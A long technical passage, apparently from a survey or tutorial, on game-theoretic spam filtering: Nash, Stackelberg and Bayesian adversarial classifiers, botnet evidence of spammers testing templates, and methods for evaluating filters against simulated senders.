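Swapping the senders between the two pairs takes even less work, since a tester who has run both games already has both sets of altered emails. Nash logistic regression would be tested on the emails altered by the Nash SVM's sender, and vice versa. The two senders differ in their loss function and in ρ₊₁, but both senders' objectives penalize squared distance, so the swap doesn't test that assumption.

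Another useful control is a filter that has the same information about the sender but does not play the equilibrium. The tester trains an ordinary classifier, computes the sender's best response to it on the learner's sample, and retrains the classifier on the altered emails. If this filter matches the Nash model on Ḋ, the advantage comes from knowing the sender's costs, not from computing an equilibrium. This is quite possible, since in the one-feature game worked out earlier, a single exchange of moves brought the filter to its equilibrium weight to three decimals.

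The Spambase experiment made the test less circular by drawing the sender's costs from a probability distribution while the Nash filter assumed their average. The Nash filter's error was fairly low when the costs varied little and high when they varied a lot. Another filter, which accounted for the whole distribution, did better. But the researchers had given that filter the same distribution they used to draw the sender's costs, so its test was still circular, even though the filter didn't have the exact costs.

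None of these variations shows what a real spammer would do. To learn that, we need to set the sender's costs using information from outside the game. They could come from measurements of how many sales a spammer loses when an advertisement changes, or from someone who does not know how the filter works. Even a rough estimate from such a source would be more informative about spammers than a precise value tuned to suit the filter.

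### Class balance and false positives

An F-measure also depends on how much of the test mail is spam. Let π be the share of spam, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate emails that the filter blocks. Then

F = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − π)/π).

As the share of spam rises, there are fewer legitimate emails to block by mistake, so the same false-positive rate lowers the score by less. A filter with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has these scores:

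| Share of spam | F-measure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.923 |
| 65% | 0.934 |
| 70% | 0.937 |
| 77% | 0.940 |

The four-way test used samples with 50% spam, while the corpora were 65% to 77% spam. Raising the share of spam from 50% to 77% adds 0.017 to this filter's score, even though the filter is unchanged. That is more than the Nash model gained against the equilibrium sender in seven of the eight rows. Scores from the balanced test therefore can't be compared with scores from the chronological test, which kept the corpora's natural mix of mail.

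Class balance can change which filter has the higher F1 score. Suppose filter A has 0.90 recall and a 0.02 false-positive rate, while filter B has 0.93 recall and a 0.06 false-positive rate. With 50% spam, A scores 0.938 and B scores 0.935. With 70% spam, A scores 0.943 and B scores 0.951, although B still blocks three times as many legitimate emails as A.

The Nash models may well resemble filter B. They train on spam whose scores the sender has lowered, so they may learn to block emails that look only slightly suspicious. The published averages don't show whether this happens, because they combine both kinds of error. On unaltered ESP mail, Nash logistic regression scored 0.033 lower than logistic regression. If, as before, logistic regression misses 7 of 200 spam emails and blocks 10 of 200 legitimate ones, about 13 more missed spam emails would produce that loss, but so would about 15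 more blocked legitimate emails. Customers might tolerate the extra spam, but a filter that blocked 25 of every 200 legitimate emails would be useless.

For this reason, a tester should report recall and the false-positive rate separately for all four cells. A provider can then apply its own weights to the two kinds of error and recalculate the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Nash model blocks 5 more legitimate emails than the ordinary classifier against either sender. It catches the same amount of spam from the passive sender and 15 more spam emails from the equilibrium sender. If a blocked legitimate email counts k times as much as a missed spam email, then a = 5k and b = 15 − 5k, so the threshold is k/3. The Nash model is better if the equilibrium sender's probability is above 33% when k = 1, or above 67% when k = 2. If k is 3 or more, the Nash model is never better.

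Some of the difference between two filters may also come from their cut-offs between spam and legitimate mail. Brückner and colleagues classified an email as spam if its score was above zero, and they tuned the models' parameters by likelihood, not F-measure. Zero may be a better cut-off for one filter than for the other. It is fairer to set each filter's cut-off so that both have the same false-positive rate on unaltered mail outside both samples, and then compare their recall on D and Ḋ.

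Two hundred legitimate emails are too few to measure the false-positive rate well. Even if a filter blocks none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 1.5%. Since the equilibrium sender hardly changes legitimate mail, the tester can measure false positives on thousands of unaltered legitimate emails without solving a larger game.

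## Senders who can test the filter, and senders whose costs are unknown

Equilibrium play is rational only if, among other things, the players move simultaneously and know each other's costs. The first condition fails if spammers can test their mail on a filter before sending it. The second fails if providers don't know what it costs a spammer to rewrite an advertisement.

### How spammers tested their mail

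Brückner and colleagues defend the assumption of simultaneous moves by pointing out that email providers do not publish full documentation of their filters. They think it is usually pessimistic to assume that a sender knows the filter exactly. But even without documentation, a spammer can find out whether a message gets through.

The most direct evidence that senders can test a filter comes from inside botnets. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues analysed 16 servers of the Cutwail botnet, which they obtained from hosting companies after takedown requests in August 2010. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free, open-source spam filter. When a customer finished a template, the software automatically ran it through the filter, and the customer could adjust the template until it evaded detection.

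The operators of an earlier botnet, Storm, appear to have tested their mail on live filters. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm in late 2007, and their paper *On the Spam Campaign Trail* describes special campaigns and email accounts for checking that new templates got past filters. Their later paper, *Spamcraft*, identifies 188 campaign runs on the same botnet. The researchers inferred that nine of these were tests because each went to at most a tenth as many addresses as any of the others, and the nine shared a template slot that no other campaign used.

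It is less clear how much the spammers changed in response. The first Storm study found about 22,000 distinct templates, far more than the number of campaigns, and took this as a sign of constant tuning against filters, but the second study undermines that inference. Storm's pharmaceutical campaigns used 69,902 distinct templates over 241 days, but only 10 distinct message bodies. Over 99% of the distinct headers differed only in a number that imitated a timestamp. The templates also drew words at random from lists, so recipients did not all get the same text, but the operators rarely rewrote the text around those words.

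Spammers also had problems other than wording. In the Cutwail records, blacklisting of the sending computers caused 16.9% of delivery errors, while only 3.5% of mail servers sent back a notice that they had flagged the content as spam. The second figure understates the effect of content filters, because a server can accept a message and then file it as junk.

All this evidence concerns two botnets between 2007 and 2010. It shows that large spam operations tested their mail, but not how common testing is today. Anyone can still use the simplest method, which is to send a message to their own mailbox at the provider.

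In game theory, moves are simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one moves later. About 65% of Storm's campaign runs lasted less than two hours, too short for a provider that retrains its filter weekly to respond. In such a run the sender effectively moves second, against a filter already in place, but does not necessarily know everything about it. Rios Insua and colleagues consider perfect knowledge of a filter almost unheard of except among insiders, and partial knowledge the most common case in security. Most real spammers therefore probably fall somewhere between the Nash sender, who has not seen the filter, and the Stackelberg sender, who knows it completely.

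### Which filter the simulated sender should answer

In the semi-artificial test, the simulated sender responds to v, the filter from its own game. A sender who can probe the deployed filter should respond to that filter instead, whether it is the ordinary classifier or the Nash model. A tester can cover the cases in between by changing what the simulated sender knows.

| What the sender has | How to simulate its move |
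|---|---|
| Its own sample of mail | Best response to v |
| A public filter | Best response to a stand-in filter trained on public mail |
| A test mailbox at the provider | A limited number of trial messages, each blocked or delivered |
| The deployed filter's weights | Best response to the deployed filter |

The second row corresponds to Cutwail's use of SpamAssassin. As with a sender who trains on separate mail, an attack tuned on a public filter works only to the extent that the public filter's weights point in the same direction as the provider's. This gives a provider some reason to prefer a filter that differs from the public ones, at least until spammers start using test mailboxes.

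For the third row, the tester can generate many variants of each spam email, submit them in random order, and let the sender keep the cheapest variant that gets through. Plotting the filter's recall against the number of trials shows how much probing it can withstand. The simulation leaves out the risk that trials expose the sender. Kreibich and colleagues note in *Spamcraft* that a test campaign reveals email addresses directly connected to the spammers.

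### The Stackelberg prediction game

A provider that expects informed senders can also train its filter for them. In the game of Brückner and Scheffer, the learner commits to w and the sender then replies. The learner solves

min over w of max over Ḋ in R(w) of θ₋₁(w, Ḋ),

where R(w) is the set of best replies, the altered samples that minimise θ₊₁(w, Ḋ) for that w. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. For every filter that the learner considers, it first has to work out what the sender would do. Such problems are hard even when all the costs and constraints are linear.

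Brückner and Scheffer make the problem manageable by solving the inner part with a formula. As in the Nash game, the sender's best reply shifts each email along the filter's weights, so one number per email, τᵢ, describes it completely:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(1/ρ₊₁) σ(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)

for a sender with logistic loss and equal factors. The learner can then minimise its own cost over w and all the τᵢ together, with these equations as constraints. With 400 emails and 400 coordinates, this leaves 800 unknowns, compared with 160,400 if the solver had to handle every coordinate of every altered email. The problem is still not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a filter that is only better than its neighbours.

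A Nash learner takes the altered emails as given, while a Stackelberg learner accounts for how its own weights determine how far the sender shifts them. In the earlier game with two emails and one feature, the ordinary classifier had a weight of 0.401 and the Nash model 0.389. A learner who commits first chooses about 0.368, because a larger weight would make the sender shift the spam email further. Its cost after the sender replies falls from 0.5994 to 0.5991. The gain is tiny here, but it can't be negative, since the learner could always commit to the Nash weight.

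#### Results on spam

Brückner and Scheffer tried three kinds of sender. One has a logistic loss, one has a loss that rises in proportion to the spam score, and the third gains whatever the learner loses. They trained a filter for each and ran the same kind of chronological test as in the 2012 study. The filter for the logistic sender did best of the three:

| Stackelberg filter (logistic sender) against | Significant wins | Significant losses | No significant difference |
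|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Invar-SVM | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Stackelberg filter, linear sender | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Stackelberg filter, worst-case sender | 48 | 9 | 23 |

The minimax filter, designed for the worst-case sender, beat logistic regression in 29 blocks and never lost to it, but Nash logistic regression beat the minimax filter in 57 blocks and lost to it in 2. This supports the view that minimax is too pessimistic for spam, although a different transformation cost might have narrowed the gap.

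The results give little reason to prefer Stackelberg to Nash. The two models performed almost equally when compared directly, and Nash did better than Stackelberg against ordinary classifiers, outperforming both the SVM and logistic regression by 72 blocks to 0. The Nash model used the 2009 version of the game, whose uniqueness proof later turned out to be wrong.

The ranking of the ordinary classifiers also changed between the two studies. In 2011, logistic regression beat the SVM in 44 blocks and lost in 6, and Invar-SVM beat the SVM 64 to 2. In the 2012 study, the SVM did better than both. The corpora and the size of the training samples were the same, so the reversals probably come from tuning or software. If such details can reverse a result as lopsided as 64 to 2, they could also reverse a lead of 57 to 5 over logistic regression.

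Like any test on archived mail, this one doesn't measure how well a Stackelberg filter performs against the sender it was built for. A tester can measure that by adding the Stackelberg filter as a third column in the four-way comparison, with an extra row in which each filter faces the sender's best response to that filter.

Brückner and Scheffer used the simulated sender to count changes. With ρ₋₁ fixed, the sender added 14.6 words to the average spam email at ρ₊₁ = 4 and 0.8 at ρ₊₁ = 1,024. A 256-fold increase in the cost parameter reduced the additions only about 18-fold. One likely reason is that the learner relies more on telling words when ρ₊₁ is high, which gives the sender more to gain from each change. The number of changes is therefore worth reporting next to ρ₊₁, because the parameter alone is a poor guide to the size of an attack.

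#### When several replies are equally good

The set R(w) can contain several replies that are equally good for the sender but hurt the learner by different amounts. An optimistic learner expects the sender to choose the least harmful of these, while a pessimistic learner prepares for the most harmful. The "max" in the learner's problem represents the pessimistic assumption.

Suppose the transformation cost in the invented game with the payoff table is 4. Against the ordinary filter, the sender then loses 6 whether or not it rewrites its mail. Against the hardened filter, it would lose 8 by rewriting, so it leaves its mail unchanged. An optimistic learner chooses the ordinary filter and expects to lose 1, but it loses 6 if the sender rewrites. A pessimistic learner chooses the hardened filter and loses 2.

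Brückner and Scheffer start from the pessimistic problem, but the "max" drops out of their solution because squared distance gives every email exactly one best altered vector. If several emails have that vector, it makes no difference to the learner which one the sender writes. This argument requires every possible vector to correspond to some email. That isn't true when emails are represented as lists of ones and zeros, because an email either contains a word or doesn't. A sender who has to add or delete whole words can face exact ties between altered vectors.

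Exact ties are rare, but near-ties matter just as much in practice. If the transformation cost is 3.9 and the learner believes it is 4.1, the learner chooses the ordinary filter and the sender rewrites. A tester can guard against this by finding every whole-word reply whose cost is within, say, 5% of the sender's minimum and scoring the filter on the most harmful one. The tester then has to search separately for each filter, because the shortcut with one number per email no longer works.

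### A probability distribution over the sender's costs

If the learner commits to a filter first, the players no longer have to move simultaneously, but the learner still has to know the sender's costs to predict the reply. Rios Insua and colleagues object to both kinds of game because they require this knowledge, which adversaries in security try to hide.

Market prices give a little information about spammers' costs. On a private spammers' forum that Stone-Gross and colleagues examined, sending a million emails cost roughly $100 to $500. Addresses at free email services sold for about half the usual price, probably because those services had better filters. That discount is a rough estimate of how much a good filter costs spammers. But it doesn't show how many sales a spammer loses by rewriting an advertisement, which the transformation cost has to measure.

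Großhans and colleagues assume that the sender knows its own cost function, while the learner has only a prior, a probability distribution over that function's parameters. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the sender plays a best response to the filter whatever its costs are, and the filter minimises the learner's cost averaged over the prior.

The payoff table becomes such a game if the transformation cost is 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise. A sender with the low cost rewrites its mail whichever filter it faces, and one with the high cost never does. The learner then loses 6p + 1(1 − p) on average with the ordinary filter and 3p + 2(1 − p) with the hardened filter, so the hardened filter is better if p is above 25%.

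Replacing the distribution of costs with its average would change the answer. If p is 50%, the average transformation cost is 3, which is neither sender's actual cost. With that cost the players cycle forever, as in the first version of this example, whereas the Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which the learner hardens the filter, the low-cost sender rewrites and the high-cost sender doesn't.

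#### Solving the Bayesian game

Großhans and colleagues found conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium when the costs are quadratic. In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, Guo, Jordan and Lin extended the result to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss. Their central condition, strict monotonicity, applies to the slopes of both players' costs. For any two different pairs of moves, the difference in slopes is multiplied by the difference in moves, and the total must be positive on average over the prior. When this condition holds, there is at most one equilibrium.

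If the prior has K possible costs, the solver needs a separate altered sample for each cost. With 400 emails, 400 coordinates and five possible costs, it must solve for 800,400 unknowns. Guo and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks one of the K costs at random in each round and updates only the filter and the emails of the sender with that cost. They prove that its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, but they did not test it on data.

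Their spam experiment uses the quadratic case, where the sender's reply has a simple form. The sender wants email i to get the score zᵢ, and the factor cᵢ measures how much it cares about this relative to the cost of altering the email. If the original score is sᵢ, the altered score is

zᵢ + (sᵢ − zᵢ) / (1 + cᵢ‖w‖²).

The sender thus moves the score part of the way to its target, and moves it further when cᵢ is larger. Suppose ‖w‖² is 1, the target is 0 and the original score is 1. If cᵢ is 1, the score falls to 0.5. If cᵢ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, a learner who plans for the average cᵢ also expects a score of 0.5, but the actual score will be either 1 or 0.33.

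Guo and colleagues insert this reply into the learner's cost, average over random draws of the factors, and minimise the result over w with Adam, a standard gradient method. The minimisation lets the sender's reply change with w, as it would for a Stackelberg learner. In a simultaneous game, the learner would hold the sender's strategy fixed while choosing its best response. The method therefore seems to compute a filter for senders who have seen it and whose costs are uncertain, although Guo and colleagues present the solution as a Bayesian equilibrium.

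#### The experiment on Spambase

Guo and colleagues used the two-sample design described earlier to compare this method with three others: the fixed-point algorithm of Großhans and colleagues, a Nash filter that treats the average cost factor as certain, and ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For each test, they drew 500 sets of cost factors from the prior. They used Gaussian, gamma and lognormal priors, varying one parameter at a time and setting the other to 1.

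The new method had the lowest error overall, and its advantage was clearest when the prior had a large mean or spread. Ridge regression and the Nash filter did reasonably well only when the spread was small.

The Gaussian results warrant some caution because, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the factors are negative unless the researchers discarded such draws. A sender with a negative factor would gain by missing its own target. For some negative factors, the reply formula divides by a number close to zero, so the alteration becomes enormous. This could inflate the errors at the large spreads, where the methods differ most. Gamma and lognormal priors avoid this problem because they produce only positive factors.

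The sender in this test plays its part of a Bayesian equilibrium under the learner's own prior, so a low error shows the value of a correct prior, not of one the provider has guessed. The Nash filter comes closest to testing wrong beliefs, but the average cost it assumed was always correct. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a provider overestimates the sender's cost of rewriting.

A defender could also correct its beliefs over time. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a defender who updates the classifier after feedback in each round and accumulates little regret. Its simulations include a game built from credit-card fraud data. Feedback may be easier to get for fraud than for spam, since cardholders report stolen money more reliably than recipients report spam.

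### Training on one set of costs and testing on another

A tester can measure directly how much wrong beliefs about the sender matter:

1. Draw separate samples for the learner and the sender, as before.
2. Choose a range of transformation costs, such as ρ₊₁ = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Set ρ₋₁ to at least 0.5 in every game, so that Nash logistic regression meets the uniqueness bound even at ρ₊₁ = 2.
3. On the learner's sample, train one Nash model for each value, and an ordinary classifier for comparison.
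4. On the sender's sample, compute the equilibrium move for each value.
5. Score all six filters on all five altered samples, and on the unaltered one.
6. Repeat with fresh samples and average the scores.
7. Plot the scores with the sender's actual ρ₊₁ on the horizontal axis and one line for each filter.

Each repetition requires only ten equilibrium computations, because every filter can be scored on every altered sample. The tester should then repeat the scoring with senders who respond to the deployed filter. Simulating these senders requires no equilibrium solver, and the results show whether wrong beliefs about costs do more harm when the sender can also probe the filter.

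The lines will mostly rise to the right, since a sender with higher costs changes its messages less and does less damage to any filter. To measure mismatch, the tester therefore compares filters that face the same sender, not the slopes of the lines. At each point on the axis, the tester subtracts a filter's score from that of the Nash model trained with the correct value. The difference is how much the wrong belief about the sender's costs lowers the filter's score.

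The loss from misjudging the transformation cost may depend on the direction of the error. In the payoff table, a learner who believes the cost is 5 when it is 1 chooses the ordinary filter and loses 6 instead of 3. A learner who believes it is 1 when it is 5 loses 2 instead of 1. If real mail shows the same asymmetry, a provider that is unsure should assume the transformation cost is low.

The line for the ordinary classifier shows how wrong the provider can be about senders' costs and still benefit from the Nash model. If the Nash model trained with ρ₊₁ = 8 stays above that line from 2 to 32, the provider can be off by a factor of four in either direction. If the lines cross at 16, the provider needs some evidence that real senders' costs are below 16.

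The same plot should include a filter trained on a prior. For logistic losses, the tester can assign a probability to each of the five values, compute each sender's reply to the current filter, and retrain the filter on all the altered emails, weighted by those probabilities. Repeating the reply and retraining steps in small increments until nothing changes gives a Bayesian equilibrium. The tester should also test the filter against a sender with a value outside the prior, such as ρ₊₁ = 1, because a prior can be wrong too.

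All these senders still pay by squared distance and differ only in how much. The tester can vary the kind of cost by giving each word j its own price aⱼ. The sender's best response to a filter w then becomes

ẋᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − σ(wᵀẋᵢ) wⱼ / (ρ₊₁aⱼ),

so a word that costs ten times as much to change moves a tenth as far for the same spam score. High prices for product names and links, and low ones for filler words, would describe a spammer who has to keep the advertisement intact. A Nash model trained with equal prices expects the sender to weaken the product names, and may have shifted its weight to other words that this spammer can change cheaply.

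## Senders who do not optimise, or who differ from one another

The simulated senders described so far minimise their costs exactly, even when the learner doesn't know those costs. They also act as a single player who controls every email. Real mail comes from many people, some of whom guess, copy each other or don't react to filters at all.

### Why the assumptions are reasonable

Spam as a whole can look optimised even if no spammer calculates anything. Spammers abandon templates that filters block, because those earn nothing, and copy templates that get through. Suppose three templates start with equal shares of the spam and cost their senders 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 per round. If every round multiplies each template's share by exp(−cost) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1, the shares after five rounds are 12%, 33% and 55%. After 20 rounds, the template with the lowest cost has 88%.

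This process needs a stable filter, since retraining changes what each template costs to use before the cheapest one can take over. It also selects only among templates that someone has tried, and the best of those may be far from the best possible email.

Merging all senders into one player is a weaker assumption than it seems. In the 2012 game, the sender's cost is a sum with one term per email, and altering one email doesn't affect the terms for the others. For a given filter, the merged player therefore alters each email exactly as that email's own sender would. The strong assumption is that all senders have the same loss function and the same ρ₊₁. A tester can relax the second part by giving email i its own parameter ρᵢ, so that the best response becomes

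ẋᵢ = xᵢ − (1/ρᵢ) σ(wᵀẋᵢ) w.

A sender who never adapts has an infinite ρᵢ. If the cost factors are equal and the smallest ρᵢ meets the uniqueness bound, the game still has a unique equilibrium, because larger values only add curvature to the sender's cost. A mixed population is therefore barely harder to simulate than a uniform one.

But a sum of independent replies can't represent spammers copying one another. If one spammer finds a trick and others adopt it within days, many emails change together, including emails whose senders would never have found the trick. The tester can approximate this by computing one alteration per campaign and applying it to every message in the campaign.

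Colbaugh and colleagues based their spam filter on a game in which the attacker adds the same vector to every email, including legitimate ones. The filter still performed well on later mail, though not necessarily because of that model.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case against assuming that attackers optimise. A gradient measures how each small change to a message would affect its score. For a linear spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights, which the equilibrium sender uses to choose its changes. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures of AI systems, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.

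They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

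This is good evidence that unsophisticated methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody optimises. The sample contains only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker had optimised a page well past the boundary, the detector would have classified it as legitimate with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that no attacker used gradients. An attacker can also find an easy alteration by trial and error, without computing a gradient.

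Little has changed since, at least in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence. It argues that the most practical attacks in this field are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the detector.

Facebook's spam detector illustrates why spammers would find it difficult to optimise exactly. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many trial messages. The detector combines results from several layers and does not give a verdict immediately. A spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer stopped it, or whether a classifier was involved. The sender in the 2012 game,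 by contrast, faces a single score and knows what raises it.

#### Experiments with human opponents

In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors that they could query but not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is too simple a measure of the effort an attack takes, because a method that saves queries may take a lot of time.

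Two competent simulated senders can therefore reasonably choose different moves against the same filter. A spammer who rents a botnet by the day may prefer a quick attack to an elegant one. Few researchers measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of them counted human effort.

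*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues. The researchers built an app that resembled those used for digital credit, and paid participants if it guessed that they had a high income. When participants could see the classifier's weights, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. When they couldn't, they often didn't even get the direction right.

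Spammers are probably less erratic than these participants, since they do this for a living and can learn from one campaign to the next. But the experiment shows that publishing a filter's weights is not enough to make people respond optimally.

### Spam written with language models

Calculating an attack may never have been the expensive part. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, as saying that the expense is in building a tool that produces diverse attacks without obvious common marks. A spammer with a language model no longer has to build much of that tool, because the model makes it cheap to produce many fluent versions of an advertisement.

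A spammer might use a language model to get past filters, but also to save on copywriters, translate an offer or sound more professional. Any of these uses is likely to make the text look more like ordinary business mail, and may lower its spam score. An estimate of how much spam language models wrote therefore can't show whether spammers are responding to filters. A gradual movement of spam towards legitimate mail can't show this either. Colbaugh and colleagues found such a movement in messages from 2001 to 2003, long before these models existed.

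A better test uses a change in one provider's filter. Suppose a provider retrains its filter to rely on different words. Researchers score the spam it receives in the following month with both the old and new filters, and do the same for spam sent to other providers. If the average score under the new filter falls by 0.8 at the first provider and by 0.7 at the others, at most 0.1 of the fall looks like a response to the new filter. The other 0.7 reflects changes that affected all the providers, such as cheaper or more fluent text.

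This comparison would miss some adaptation, because spammers often send the same template to several providers, so a large provider's new filter could affect the spam that everybody receives. The test works best when only some providers make the change and campaigns target particular providers.

If language models only make rewriting easier, the tester can represent them with a lower ρ₊₁, or with smaller penalties for changing words that have easy substitutes. If spammers also use the models to search for versions that a particular filter lets through, the tester needs to simulate a sender who reacts to that filter.

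### Noisy choice

One way to simulate an imperfect sender is to let it make mistakes, but fewer expensive ones than cheap ones. It chooses move k with probability

P(k) = exp(−λ · costₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−λ · costⱼ),

where λ measures how reliably it picks low-cost moves. Economists call this rule a logit or quantal response. Researchers also use it to model human attackers in security games, where a defender has to spread a limited number of guards over many targets.

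For three moves that cost 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the probabilities are as follows.

| λ | Cost 0.7 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 0.4 | Sender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.470 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.413 |

At λ = 0 the sender chooses at random, and as λ grows the sender's choices approach the exact best response. The probabilities at λ = 5 equal the template shares after five rounds of selection in the earlier example, because multiplying by exp(−cost) five times is the same as using λ = 5. The rule can therefore describe one sender who makes mistakes or a population that slowly abandons bad templates.

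The value of λ means little by itself, since doubling all the costs has the same effect as doubling λ. Reporting how much the sender's mistakes raise its average cost is more informative. At λ = 5, that average is 0.07 higher than an exact optimiser's.

The rule's probabilities also depend on how the tester lists the moves. If the list includes two nearly identical versions of the most expensive move, they have a combined probability of 22%, compared with 12% for a single version, although the sender has no new option. A tester should therefore remove near-copies from the list before applying the rule.

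#### Noise in the aim instead of the move

Noisy choice works badly if the sender can change every coordinate of an email freely. Suppose a sender has a linear loss, 400 coordinates, λ = 5 and κ = 2, where κ is the reduction in score that an exact best response achieves. That best response has a transformation cost of κ/2 = 1. Applying the noisy rule to all possible altered emails adds random changes in every coordinate, which raise the average cost by 400/(2λ) = 40. The score varies around its target with a standard deviation of only 0.63. The sender's average cost is therefore 41 times that of the best response, mostly because of changes that do not affect the score.

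Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise to the sender's view of the filter. In their noisy response model, each sender plays an exact best response to w + ξ, the filter's true weights w plus random noise ξ. They point out that adding noise to the response itself could make senders spend more than a favourable decision is worth to them.

In the spam game, the tester should also keep the sender's transformation cost constant. Random noise makes the vector w + ξ longer than w, so the sender shifts its emails further as well as in a worse direction. If ξ is as long as w and at right angles to it, a linear-loss sender's transformation cost doubles, but the score falls by the same amount as without noise. If the tester then shortens the shift to restore the original cost, the sender achieves 71% of the reduction that a perfectly aimed sender would.

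The sender in the two-sample test already resembles a spammer who is mistaken about the filter, because it targets a filter computed from its own emails. Its error comes from sampling, so it is largest for rare words. A real spammer's errors may follow a different pattern, for example if they come from outdated beliefs about which words filters penalise.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating the amount of noise by surveying people about how they perceive the classifier, which is hardly an option with spammers. They also prove a bound on how much a wrong estimate can raise the error rate:

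√(m · |σ² − σ̂²| / min(σ², σ̂²)),

where m is the number of features, σ² is the true variance of the noise and σ̂² is the estimate. For a filter with 1,000 words and an estimate that is off by 1%, the bound is 3.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing about a filter of that size. A tester should try several levels of noise instead of relying on one estimate.

### Games in which both players randomise

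Rota Bulò and colleagues make randomness part of the players' strategies. In their game, the learner chooses an average and a spread for each of the filter's weights, and the sender does the same for each coordinate of each email. Both players choose these values to minimise their expected costs, then draw their actual moves from the corresponding normal distributions. This has some basis in practice, since spammers pad messages with random dictionary words, and a filter with random weights is harder for them to study.

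Players randomise deliberately in this model, so it doesn't represent mistakes. But Rota Bulò and colleagues also ran an experiment on what happens when the attacker departs from the equilibrium.

The researchers drew 1,000 training emails and 1,000 validation emails from the first 5,000 in TREC 2007, and about 2,000 test emails from the next 5,000. The filters could use 1,000 words. The attacker was not a player in any of the games. It had the filter's exact weights and could add or remove a limited number of whole words in each spam email, starting with those with the largest weights. For each limit, they measured how much spam a filter caught when its cut-off blocked 1% of legitimate mail. They repeated the experiment five times.

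Without an attack, all the filters did similarly well. As the attacker changed more words, the randomised Nash SVM and Invar-SVM held up better than the ordinary SVM, but the 2012 Nash SVM did not. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the difference to the two better filters spreading their weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more words to lower a message's score by the same amount.

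This reverses part of the ranking from the chronological tests, in which the Nash SVM clearly beat both the ordinary SVM and Invar-SVM. One possible reason is that the equilibrium sender spreads small fractional changes over many words, whereas this attacker switches a few important words on or off, so a filter well prepared for the first can be poorly prepared for the second.

Rota Bulò and colleagues chose each filter's parameters to maximise its average performance under the same kind of attack on the validation emails. This gave all the filters an advantage that a provider facing an unknown spammer would lack. The Nash SVM still failed to beat the ordinary SVM, which had the same advantage. We would expect this if the Nash SVM's better results elsewhere came largely from well-chosen regularisation, but five repetitions on one corpus aren't enough to establish that they did.

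The same two filters did better against PDF malware. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the malicious code. The randomised Nash SVM and Invar-SVM were significantly more robust than the other two, but caught slightly less malware when there was no attack.

They also question the emphasis on a unique equilibrium. A tester can always meet the uniqueness condition by regularising the players more strongly, but this weakens the simulated attacker and may leave the filter less prepared for a real one. That is a fair objection to a filter's design, but a tester who uses separate samples and gives up uniqueness again risks a mismatch between the two players' equilibria.

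### Simulating the attacker from the defender's beliefs

Rios Insua and colleagues reject the assumption of common knowledge, under which each player knows the other's costs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which treats the filter's design as a decision by one party, the defender, who is uncertain about the other. The defender proceeds as follows:

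1. Write down the attacker's decision problem, including its possible moves, its costs and what it believes about the filter.
2. Assign a probability distribution to everything in that problem that the defender doesn't know.
3. Draw one set of values from these distributions and find the attacker's best move for them.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The frequencies of the moves are the defender's forecast.
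5. Choose the filter with the lowest expected cost under that forecast.

Each simulated attacker still optimises, but its beliefs may be mistaken. This is the main difference from the Bayesian game described earlier, where the sender's beliefs about the filter are correct in equilibrium.

In the invented game with the payoff table, rewriting saves the sender 4 against the ordinary filter and 2 against the hardened one, before the transformation cost. A sender who thinks the filter is hardened with probability q will rewrite if the transformation cost is below 4 − 2q. If the defender considers every q from 0 to 1 equally likely, and every transformation cost from 0 to 8 equally likely, the simulated sender rewrites in 37.5% of draws. The defender's expected cost is then 2.875 with the ordinary filter and 2.375 with the hardened one, so the defender hardens the filter.

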